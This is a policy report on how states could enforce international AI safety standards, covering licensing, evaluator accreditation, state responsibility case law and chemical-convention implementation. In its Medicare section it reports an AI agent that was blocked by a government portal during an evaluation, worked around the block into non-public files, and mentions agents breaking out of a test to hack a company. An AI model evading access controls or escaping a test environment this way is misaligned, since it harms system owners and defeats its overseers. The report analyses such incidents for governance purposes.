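# State duties to enforce international AI safety standards: licensing, liability and the accreditation of evaluators

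## What states would enforce, and against whom

International AI safety standards are rules, agreed between governments, for building and running the most capable general-purpose AI models without causing severe harm. Governments and researchers are mostly concerned about cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and models that escape human control. A treaty containing such standards would bind states, but private companies, which are not parties to treaties, train most of the models, rent out most of the data centres and do much of the testing. A government that joined would therefore be making a promise about how companies behave, which it could keep only through its own laws and officials.

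As of December 2026, no known binding treaty in force requires states to enforce international AI safety standards. Some countries have relevant domestic laws, groups of governments have signed non-binding declarations, and researchers have drafted a fair number of treaties that no state has adopted. These are easy to confuse because they all use much the same words, such as testing, standards and accountability.

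### From an agreed standard to a company

Suppose governments agree by treaty that nobody should release a highly capable model without first testing whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. The treaty binds governments, and as a rule it places no direct duty on developers. A State party (a state that has accepted a treaty now in force for it) then passes a law that requires certain companies to run the test and puts a national authority in charge. The authority receives the results, decides whether they are good enough, and has some power over a company that refuses or fails. Companies don't have to change anything until this law is in place. Even then, if the authority has no staff who can read a biology evaluation, a company could satisfy the requirement by submitting almost anything.

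The standard can come from several places. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, points to the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each state has one member in ISO, which may be a private body, so a government could end up enforcing a text that its officials did not help write. Kristina Fort, whose work the review covers, would have AI safety institutes write standards as well. These are the public bodies that the UK, the US, Japan and several others have set up to test advanced models. Fort expects them to work faster than the ISO subcommittee, though perhaps with less legitimacy. Robert Trager and colleagues would create a new international organisation to set standards and certify whole jurisdictions.

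Among companies, the main target is the frontier developer, meaning a company or other body that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Several developers already have a risk management framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with written rules for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models. These are company policies that the company can rewrite. A state could require every frontier developer to have such a framework, prescribe what goes into it, and penalise a developer that ignores its own rules.

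Compute providers, which own or rent out the large clusters on which developers train and run models, are attractive to regulators because chips and data centres are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Girish Sastry and colleagues, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and can refuse to serve one. This leaves a gap when a developer owns its clusters, as Google does, because no outside supplier can monitor its use or refuse it service.

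The remaining group is third-party evaluators, which are independent of the developer and test its models or audit its safety practices. METR and Apollo Research are two private examples. Developers have a conflict of interest when they run tests that could delay their own products, although they know their models best and sometimes argue that this makes them the best testers. A state that relies on an evaluator's report needs a way to know that the evaluator is competent and not beholden to the developer. Accreditation is formal recognition of this by an authorised body.

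### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by recommending a conditional AI safety treaty, which contains the clearest single list of state duties. It is a researchers' proposal that no government has adopted. They would like the treaty to cover public and private developers and military and civilian models, and they think it could work only if both the US and China joined.

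The duties begin at a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold works as a first filter because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and more capability can mean more risk. The proposed treaty contains no figure, so the safety institutes would set one, revise it, decide how to calculate it, and add other measures if compute alone proved too crude. Among the proposals in the review, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and the campaign group PauseAI at 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times higher. The EU's AI Act also uses 10<sup>25</sup>, to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any figure would become outdated because algorithms improve and the same ability takes less compute each year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think regulators may need to revise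 thresholds as often as every couple of months. A State party would therefore need a domestic law that refers to a number that someone outside its parliament can change at short notice.

Above the threshold, states would have to require audits of the models themselves. Safety institutes or other public bodies would run at least some of these audits, during development as well as before release, at intervals the institutes approve. They would need more access than ordinary users, who can only type something in and read what comes out. With the fullest access, evaluators can examine the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and train it further to see what it can be made to do. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.

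The legal test is whether the institutes are convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunction or malicious use. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and researchers disagree about whether it belongs there. Miotti and Wasil think it does, and point out that developers in other high-risk industries have to supply positive evidence of safety. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and notes that a test may prove little. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but answering them correctly does not show that it could help an amateur build a weapon. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An institute applying the treaty's test would therefore be relying on incomplete evidence to judge a product worth a great deal of money.

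If the judgement goes against the model, the State party must ensure that development pauses. This looks like the most demanding duty on the list. Developers mostly deal with the institutes voluntarily, according to Scholefield and colleagues, so a state would have to create a legal right of access to unfinished models and empower an authority to stop a training run. Other governments would often have to rely on that state's report of the result. Marta Ziosi and colleagues, also in the review, expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, and conclude that institutes would need to recognise each other's findings.

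The treaty would also require developers to undergo security and governance audits, which accredited private bodies could carry out. Security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Governance audits would examine a developer's risk management procedures and safety culture. The idea of safety culture comes from the nuclear industry, where inspectors read documents and interview staff to find out whether safety gets priority in practice. Merlin Stein and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight for this kind of audit, partly because such audits are less likely to expose sensitive information.

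Cloud compute providers would have to identify their customers and report, as best they can, how much compute each one uses. This duty is modeled on know-your-customer rules in banking. Under Janet Egan and Heim's proposal for the US, providers would collect information about a customer company, its personnel and its intended uses, and report any customer that fits a high-risk profile defined by the government. States would check this information against other evidence, such as customs records, energy use and site visits.

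Scholefield and colleagues recommend that governments start now, without waiting for a treaty, on security audits, governance audits and customer checks, which have precedents in other industries. Hardware that can verify where a chip is and what it is doing needs more research, and so do the evaluations that the pause would depend on.

### What governments have signed

Governments have not yet gone nearly as far. On 21 September 2026, Finland's President, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories. It calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious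 incidents, and on UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Although the Call uses the word "mandatory", it is not a binding regulation, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It creates no agency or global testing regime and sets no technical thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate all of these.

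The second text came seven weeks later, on 9 November, after a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted in Paris and by video. The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), and the French presidency as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Unlike the September Call, it has company signatories. The Dutch government lists nine: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press lists differ slightly; *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies, including Sakana AI, and only six states. Governments divide as follows, based on the official lists at publication.

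| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| Signed both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| September Call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
| Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Neither | Among others, the United States, China and India |

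Three clauses of the Paris text directly concern enforcement. The signatories commit to credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation, and to strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. The policymakers among them also recognise a need for legal frameworks that clarify responsibility and accountability for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

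The commitments on standards, evaluation and liability are weaker than they first appear. Complying with national authorities' standards means very little in a country whose authority has set none. The joint commitment to independent evaluation is firm, but in their own paragraph the developers commit only to supporting evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Governments recognise a need to address liability but do not undertake to legislate, and part of the stated purpose is to give AI companies legal certainty. The developers' firmest promise is to have mechanisms that can stop model operations within their control, including during training and internal use.

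The absences matter more here than they would in an ordinary declaration of principle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris. The US, which has the most direct power over all three, did not, although Stanciuc reported that its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the UK, France and Japan were missing from the September list, but they joined the Paris text. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which is in slight tension with the promise of a common framework.

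The French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. These criticisms seem plainly right, since the declaration contains no deadline or penalty.

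Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, had already made a different complaint about the September Call. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the US could enforce existing European law and existing laws against computer attacks today, and make developers liable. He has a point about speed, but laws against hacking mostly apply after an intrusion and give no one the right to test a model before its release. Making developers liable would also require national law and courts willing to apply it, so his alternative needs most of the same national laws and institutions.

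No newer agreement closes the gap. On 12 November British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work between their countries' AI bodies on testing and evaluation (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). The following week the US, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes as a commitment to protect sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains. That commitment is mainly about keeping AI technology secure, not regulating the companies that develop it. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as the first legally binding AI treaty. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*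 (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to establish an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai. Founding an organisation is a separate step from accepting duties to police developers at home. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

### Two older regimes

States have faced this problem before, with chemicals and with nuclear power. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges its parties to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees it. The parties banned the weapons because they accept no legitimate use for them, but they could not ban the ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both inks and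 mustard gas, so the prohibition depends on a chemical's intended use. The CWC therefore also covers private industry, even though nearly everything it makes is lawful. Civil plants that handle listed substances have to declare their activities and accept inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 (CNS) covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Governments wanted the electricity, so the convention accepts the industry's existence and obliges each party to regulate it through a national regulator and a licensing system. It has no equivalent of the OPCW. The parties report on their own performance and question one another at review meetings, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acts as secretariat. The IAEA's compulsory inspections are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material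 to weapons, while the CNS leaves reactor safety to the state where the reactor stands. This complicates the popular comparison with the IAEA, which Støre used to describe the institution he wants for AI, as reported in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is closer to the CNS in treating development as lawful and subject to oversight, and closer to the CWC in providing for inspections and for a halt when the risk is too high.

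## When a state answers for what private companies do

International law generally holds a state responsible only for its own conduct. If a frontier developer's model cripples a hospital network abroad, the law therefore does not treat this as an attack by the developer's home government. But the government may have broken a duty of its own if it let the company operate without adequate rules or supervision. Nearly all the obligations an AI treaty would place on governments depend on that duty.

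### Whose act it is

The basic rules come from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, police and courts. It is also responsible for private bodies that its law empowers to exercise public authority, for people who act on its orders, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. It is not responsible for the conduct of other private people and companies. Without this limit, a state would be responsible to other states for every fraud or burglary its nationals commit there.

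Article 8 of the UN's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) attributes private conduct to a state when the person acts on the state's instructions or under its "direction or control". If a developer uses its model to attack a foreign ministry's servers on an intelligence agency's instructions, the attack counts as the state's own act. A defence contract or a subsidy for a data centre provides much weaker grounds for attribution. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, declined to treat the acts of the Nicaraguan contras in general as American acts, although the US had financed, trained and equipped them.

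Attribution could matter more for the institutions a treaty would create. A public AI safety institute is a state organ, so if it wrongly clears a model, the mistake is the state's own. A state might also answer directly for a private evaluator if a statute let the evaluator issue approvals with legal force, but probably not if the evaluator only wrote reports for officials to consider.

A state can breach international law even when someone else did the damage. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy as treaties required. The court did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, and it treated the occupation as Iran's own act only after Iranian leaders endorsed it.

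### Effort and outcome

A duty of result requires a particular outcome. An AI treaty might require each national authority to tell other parties about a serious incident within 72 hours. If the authority sends nothing in that time, the state is in breach, however hard its officials worked.

A duty of conduct requires a state to make a serious effort, and the level of effort it owes is called due diligence. A treaty might, for example, require states to prevent developers from releasing models that can carry out major cyberattacks unaided. A state with sound laws, competent inspectors and a record of using both would probably have met that duty even if a developer deceived the inspectors and released such a model.

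*Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on seabed mining by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, held that a state's "responsibility to ensure" a company's compliance is a duty of conduct. The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require states to ensure that development of a dangerous model pauses. On the tribunal's reading of "ensure", a state whose best efforts failed to stop the training run would have complied. Drafters who want to require a result would have to say so, perhaps by writing that no such run may continue on a party's territory.

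### From a smelter to a shared river

The oldest case usually cited concerns a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the US sent the dispute to arbitration. In its final award in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and imposed operating rules, including monitoring and limits on emissions.

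Applied to AI, the award would require a host state to stop a developer's operations from doing serious damage abroad, and perhaps to impose continuous monitoring once damage had occurred. It gives much less guidance on what to do before any damage occurs. Proof would also be harder to get, because the best evidence of what a model did is often in the developer's own logs, whereas investigators could measure the smelter's fumes from the American side.

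The International Law Commission dealt with precaution in a separate set of articles, also from 2001, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. These articles set out general rules for activities that are lawful but dangerous. The state of origin must "take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm" or at least minimise the risk. The Commission's commentary, which ITLOS quotes, describes this as a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee against harm. The articles also require prior authorisation, a risk assessment, and notice to states likely to be affected.

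A government hosting a frontier developer would therefore need to know about hazardous training or deployment in advance, have it assessed, and be able to refuse permission. The articles' definition of risk suits AI well because it includes a low probability of disastrous harm. Their scope is a weaker fit, since they cover harm through an activity's physical consequences. That might include an explosion at a chemical plant after an AI-run attack, but it does not obviously include copied files. The articles are not a treaty, although parts of them reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as law.

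In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice had to apply due diligence to an actual factory. Uruguay had authorised a very large mill on the river that forms its border with Argentina, over Argentina's strenuous objections (Payne, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, 2010). The mill opened in November 2007. Uruguay had also authorised a smaller mill, which its Spanish sponsors abandoned in 2006 (Maljean-Dubois and Richard, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*).

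The court's own summary, ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), records that Uruguay breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina and their joint river commission while the projects were being planned. The court found no breach over the pollution itself. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) reports that the court saw no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had fallen short of due diligence.

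The judgment is most useful for its account of what diligence involves. A state must adopt appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and monitor public and private operators. The court also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, but it left the assessment's scope and content to each state. By analogy, a government that hosts a frontier developer would need its own means of supervision, because passing a law and relying on the company's assurances would not be vigilant enough. It would also want a risk assessment before approving a hazardous model. A government that thought it had been harmed would still face Argentina's problem of proving that another state's supervision was poor.

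### The seabed opinion

Seabed mining is a closer match for AI than pulp mills, because its treaty regime depends on private companies following international rules. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can explore the seabed beyond national waters only if it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. In 2008 two Pacific island states, Nauru and Tonga, sponsored applications by private companies. Nauru, which could not afford to mine the seabed itself, warned the Authority that an accident could cost a sponsor more money than the sponsor had, and asked for legal advice on what a sponsor might owe. The Authority's council turned this request into three general questions, which the eleven judges of the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea answered unanimously in February 2011.

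The chamber held that a contractor that breaks the rules is liable for the actual damage, while the sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage. The chamber refused to presume causation, so the claimant has to prove it. It also rejected strict liability for sponsoring states, which would have made them pay whether or not they had been careless.

If a treaty requires a cyber test, a developer skips it, and its model later breaks into a foreign bank, the developer's omission does not by itself put its government in breach. The government's position is much worse if its authority knew the company was skipping tests and did nothing, but the claimant would still have to show that proper supervision would have prevented the break-in.

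A sponsoring state is not liable for damage caused by its contractor if the state has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures to secure effective compliance", which gives governments a reason to regulate well.

The state needs laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" within its own legal system. It can choose how to design them, but must act reasonably and in good faith. It must make the contractor's obligations enforceable, and the chamber suggested active supervision, penalties for non-compliance, and rules on the contractor's finances and technical capacity. The measures must stay in force for as long as the contract does, cover obligations that continue after exploration ends, and keep up with current standards. National rules on protecting the marine environment cannot be weaker than the Authority's.

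A private agreement between the state and the company is not enough. The chamber objected that such agreements may be secret, which makes it hard to check what the state has done, and that outsiders cannot rely on them. A state would therefore fail this test if it relied only on developers' voluntary dealings with its safety institute, however cooperative the developers were.

The effort required of a state depends on the risk and on current knowledge. The chamber considered exploiting minerals riskier than exploring for them, so it expected more diligence from the sponsoring state. It also held that a state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. This is probably the most demanding part of the opinion for AI, because a government could not use an inconclusive evaluation to justify doing nothing.

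Sponsoring states also have what the chamber called direct obligations, which include helping the Authority supervise mining, applying a precautionary approach, and making compensation available through their courts. The exemption for careful regulators does not cover these obligations. An AI treaty could use the same structure, with a duty of diligence over what developers do and separate duties to run a national authority, report incidents and admit reviewers.

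The chamber held that the general duties apply equally to developed and developing countries, so Nauru's size and poverty did not reduce them. Otherwise, companies might look for "sponsoring States 'of convenience'" with weak controls. The precautionary duty can still vary with a state's scientific and technical capabilities. A country that wants to attract AI data centres would therefore find it hard to argue that it cannot afford inspectors, though it might reasonably expect to use another country's test results.

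The chamber's scheme leaves a victim uncompensated when a contractor causes damage it cannot pay for and its sponsor has done everything required. Some governments argued that the sponsor should cover the remainder. The chamber found no basis for this and suggested a trust fund instead.

The analogy with AI fails in one important respect, because no government has sponsored OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Sponsorship is a deliberate act in which a state certifies that it assumes responsibility for a named company. The convention's drafters did not think nationality or control alone would secure compliance. An AI treaty would therefore have to create the link between state and developer, for instance by making each state answer for the developers it licenses.

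### The climate opinion

In 2025 the International Court of Justice considered climate change, a much more diffuse harm. The UN General Assembly had asked it what states must do about climate change and what follows if they fail. The court's opinion, delivered on 23 July, was unanimous but is not binding, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes. The court found that climate treaties, customary law and other sources require states to exercise due diligence, including by regulating private emitters.

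Under the ICJ's climate opinion, a company's emissions do not become the state's, but the state may be responsible for failing to take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures", as quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*. The standard is "stringent" and depends partly on scientific information and current standards, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Implications from the ICJ's Climate Opinion for Sovereigns and Businesses*. Anyone claiming reparation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between breach and injury. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* describes this test as flexible enough to cover cumulative harm. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that a state cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that others polluted too.

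If the same reasoning applied to AI, a host government could be in breach for passing no relevant law. Its position would become harder to defend as agreed standards developed, because even non-binding texts such as the Paris Declaration could become evidence of what a careful government does, at least for governments that signed. Causation might be easier to prove than with greenhouse gases, since the damage may be traceable to one company's model. But the court was interpreting climate treaties and a customary duty to protect the environment, and another court could accept that reasoning in full without finding an equivalent duty to prevent harm by software.

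### When the activity is spread across countries

Suppose a company incorporated in the US trains a model, runs it in a Norwegian data centre and keeps a copy of the weights in Singapore. The model then disables a hospital network in Kenya. The cases above suggest three ways to connect a state to the harm.

Territory is the most familiar basis for a state's duty. Norway, for example, can send inspectors into a data centre on its territory and order the power off. But officials may know very little about what the chips are computing, and diligence does not require a government to act on information it could not reasonably have obtained. Norway's duty would depend largely on whether it had required the data centre's owner to identify customers and watch for suspicious use.

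The US is connected to the company by nationality. International law usually treats a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated, and that state can pass laws about what its companies do abroad. American officials could also question the people who design the model and decide when to release it. In this example, the US probably has the most effective means of prevention, so the case for a duty is strongest for the US.

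A test based on control covers arrangements that a test based on nationality would miss. The seabed regime requires a second sponsor when another state, or its nationals, effectively controls the contractor, and the sponsors are jointly liable unless the Authority's rules provide otherwise. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* reports that the International Court of Justice likewise considered private actors within a state's "jurisdiction or effective control" in its climate opinion. If a developer put its riskiest work in a foreign subsidiary, its home government might still be responsible.

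Several states can therefore owe a duty at once, each answering for its own failures. Singapore's connection is the weakest, because the model is only stored there. It might still have to make some effort to secure the server, since a thief could run the model anywhere. Once a developer has published its weights for anyone to download, no state controls all the copies, so most of the useful supervision has to happen before release.

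Kenya, as the victim, can prosecute a crime that takes effect on its territory, but it cannot search a server in Oslo or question an engineer in San Francisco without the other government's consent. Under existing law it has some basis to complain against two or three governments, but no general rule determines which of them must investigate or hand over the logs.

### The Medicare portal

A real incident in 2026 raised most of these questions, although it did far less damage. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking for information on public medicine spending as part of an internal evaluation. A portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked its requests. The agent tried other methods and reached areas closed to the public, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026). It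 accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) noted that the exact technique was not public.

The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that process claims. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models "took actions we did not intend". The Australian government has found no sign of a wider compromise.

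OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The 84-day delay angered the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. OpenAI sent the notice on 10 September to a public mailbox for reporting vulnerabilities. Services Australia told the country's cyber security agency on 15 September, and Albanese's office heard the following weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays inside the Australian government too.

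Australia set up a taskforce, partly to find out whether its existing law covers autonomous actions by AI models, and considered referring the case to the federal police. Those steps concern OpenAI. A claim against the United States would be separate and looks weak on the public facts.

The intrusion was not an act of the US government. OpenAI is a private company, and the published accounts do not suggest that US officials ordered the evaluation or directed the agent. No AI treaty required the US to supervise such tests, so the US had only the general customary duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice recognised this duty in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. Australia would have to show that the US knew, or should have known, that AI agents were likely to break into foreign systems.

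The United States could argue that it had no comparable public warning when the Medicare intrusion happened in June. OpenAI did not disclose until late July, about five weeks later, that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked the start-up Hugging Face. This defence gets weaker with each incident, because the standard of diligence rises with what a state knows, and it would be hard to use for a similar break-in today.

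The amount of harm is a further obstacle, because due diligence in the environmental cases concerns significant damage and the agent seems to have caused little. Governments disagree about whether entering a state's computer system without damaging it violates that state's sovereignty, even when the intruder is another government. They also disagree about how far the duty of due diligence applies to private activity online.

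Australia could argue that the US lets companies run capable agents on the open internet without a federal duty to contain them or report intrusions promptly, and that laws against hacking are not reasonable prevention. The US could not answer that Congress had failed to act or that regulation was a matter for California, because a state cannot use its internal law to excuse a breach of international law. But Australia would first have to establish that international law requires such prevention. It would also need a court with jurisdiction, and the US withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

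A treaty could settle much of this in a few clauses by making the developer's home state responsible for supervising internal tests as well as public releases, and by counting any unauthorised entry into a government system as a reportable incident, even if no one suffers damage. If it had also set a 72-hour deadline from discovery and a fixed channel between governments, Canberra would have received notice by 14 August. Only a separate duty to monitor agents during tests could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. The treaty would bind the US only if the US joined.

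### Whether due diligence is too vague to enforce

These cases give plenty of support to a sceptic who thinks a treaty built on due diligence would let states make large promises at almost no risk. The seabed chamber admitted that the content of due diligence "may not easily be described in precise terms". The court in *Pulp Mills* required an impact assessment without saying what it should contain. A government accused of lax supervision can nearly always point to a statute, an office and some correspondence, and a foreign government has little chance of proving that these were inadequate.

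This criticism of customary law seems right, but *Pulp Mills* also suggests the remedy. Argentina lost on the open-ended question of whether Uruguay had tried hard enough to prevent pollution. It won where the river treaty specified steps, because a court can check fairly easily whether a government sent the required information before it authorised a mill. Treaty drafters can turn much of the duty of diligence into similar steps by specifying tests, inspection intervals, reporting deadlines and the minimum legal powers a national authority must have.

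States' duties can also become more exact without a new treaty. The Seabed Authority's first mining regulations, on metallic nodules, did not mention "best environmental practices", but its later regulations on sulphide deposits did, and the chamber read the older rules in the light of the newer ones.

Specific duties work only where it is clear what to require. Drafters could already set a deadline for reporting incidents or require companies to check their customers. For loss of control, which no test can yet rule out, a treaty would have to rely on a general duty to make a serious effort to prevent it. That duty would also give other states grounds to object if a government met every deadline but collected reports that nobody read.

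## Writing the duty into national law: statutes, regulators and penalties

A treaty can specify which laws governments must pass, rather than leaving each one to decide what a serious effort involves. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) does this in about a page. The convention's parties have had nearly thirty years to comply, and their record is probably the best guide to what the drafters of an AI treaty could expect.

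### Five steps in the chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban binds governments but does not directly bind a private chemist who makes sarin. Article VII therefore requires each State party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do.

The state must also make these acts crimes, but it can punish reporting failures less severely. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) explains that breaches of the main prohibitions require criminal penalties, whereas a company that fails to report its trade in listed chemicals must face some sanction. An AI treaty would need a similar distinction, probably with a short list of crimes, because developing AI is lawful. The list might include continuing a training run after an order to stop or giving an evaluator false results, but probably not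 sending in an incident report two days late.

The third step extends the criminal law to the state's own citizens wherever they are. A citizen who helps a foreign army make mustard gas should face prosecution at home. If drafters of AI rules copied this wording, they would leave a large gap, because it covers only natural persons and a frontier developer is a company. If a developer moved its riskiest training to a foreign subsidiary, its home state would have to be able to prosecute any of the state's citizens who worked there, but this step would not require the state to extend its criminal law to the subsidiary. The drafters would have to add companies, including foreign ones that a domestic company controls.

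Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other parties. This can be an ordinary regulator, a small office or a committee. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a system with a joint meeting of ministries at the centre and further bodies at local level.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires each state to tell the OPCW what it has done to implement the convention, and to give other parties legal assistance. An AI treaty would need the same duty of legal assistance, since investigators may need logs held in another country to explain an accident.

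Botswana's implementing act is an example of such a statute. The contents list in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* includes declarations for listed chemicals, inspectors with powers of entry and search, seizure of weapons, jurisdiction over acts abroad, and a bar on superior orders as a defence. An AI statute could follow much the same outline, with models in place of chemicals.

### The record after 28 years

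By 31 July 2025, 130 of the CWC's 193 parties had laws covering all of the OPCW's "initial measures", the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants it must declare. Another 36 had laws covering some of the measures. The other 27 had either passed no such laws or not reported any to the OPCW.

The total was 107 in 2013, so it has grown by about two countries a year. At that pace the last party would finish in the late 2050s. The easiest step is to set up a national authority, which 192 parties have done and only Somalia has not.

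All 23 parties in Eastern Europe have complete laws, as do 26 of the 29 in the Western group, but only 25 of the 52 in Africa. The OPCW says the shortfall arises partly because some governments have more urgent priorities. It also cites elections that replace the politicians who had learned the subject, ministries that fail to coordinate, staff who leave without handing over their files, and, in a few countries, the lack of anyone with the expertise to draft the law. None of these reasons is opposition to the treaty, so better arguments for it would not fix the shortfall.

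The count is also less reliable than it looks, because it is based on governments' own reports and the OPCW generally leaves a country's status unchanged when its government does not reply. Only nine of the 27 parties with no reported law answered the 2025 request for an update. The figures cover only statutes, not whether governments inspect factories or prosecute offenders. However, 153 parties have fully enacted the central ban on chemical weapons, and 150 have the accompanying criminal penalties. Some of the 63 parties with incomplete laws therefore lack only more routine provisions, such as reporting on trade.

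A similar shortfall in AI laws would perhaps not matter very much for the duties on frontier developers, since a handful of countries host nearly all of these developers, and one missing law in the United States or China would matter more than fifty elsewhere. It would matter more for data centres and stolen model weights, which can end up anywhere. Kenya, which signed the September Call, and Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Declaration, are among the 27 parties with no reported CWC law, although both have drafts. Their signatures on the AI texts may be sincere, but they are weak evidence that a statute would follow.

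For drafters of AI law, the most useful figure is the share of parties that updated their national law after the convention changed. In 2019 the parties added several chemicals, including the Novichok family of nerve agents, to the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The change bound every party from 7 June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties (43%) had put it into effect in national law, another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had not made the change or had not reported it.

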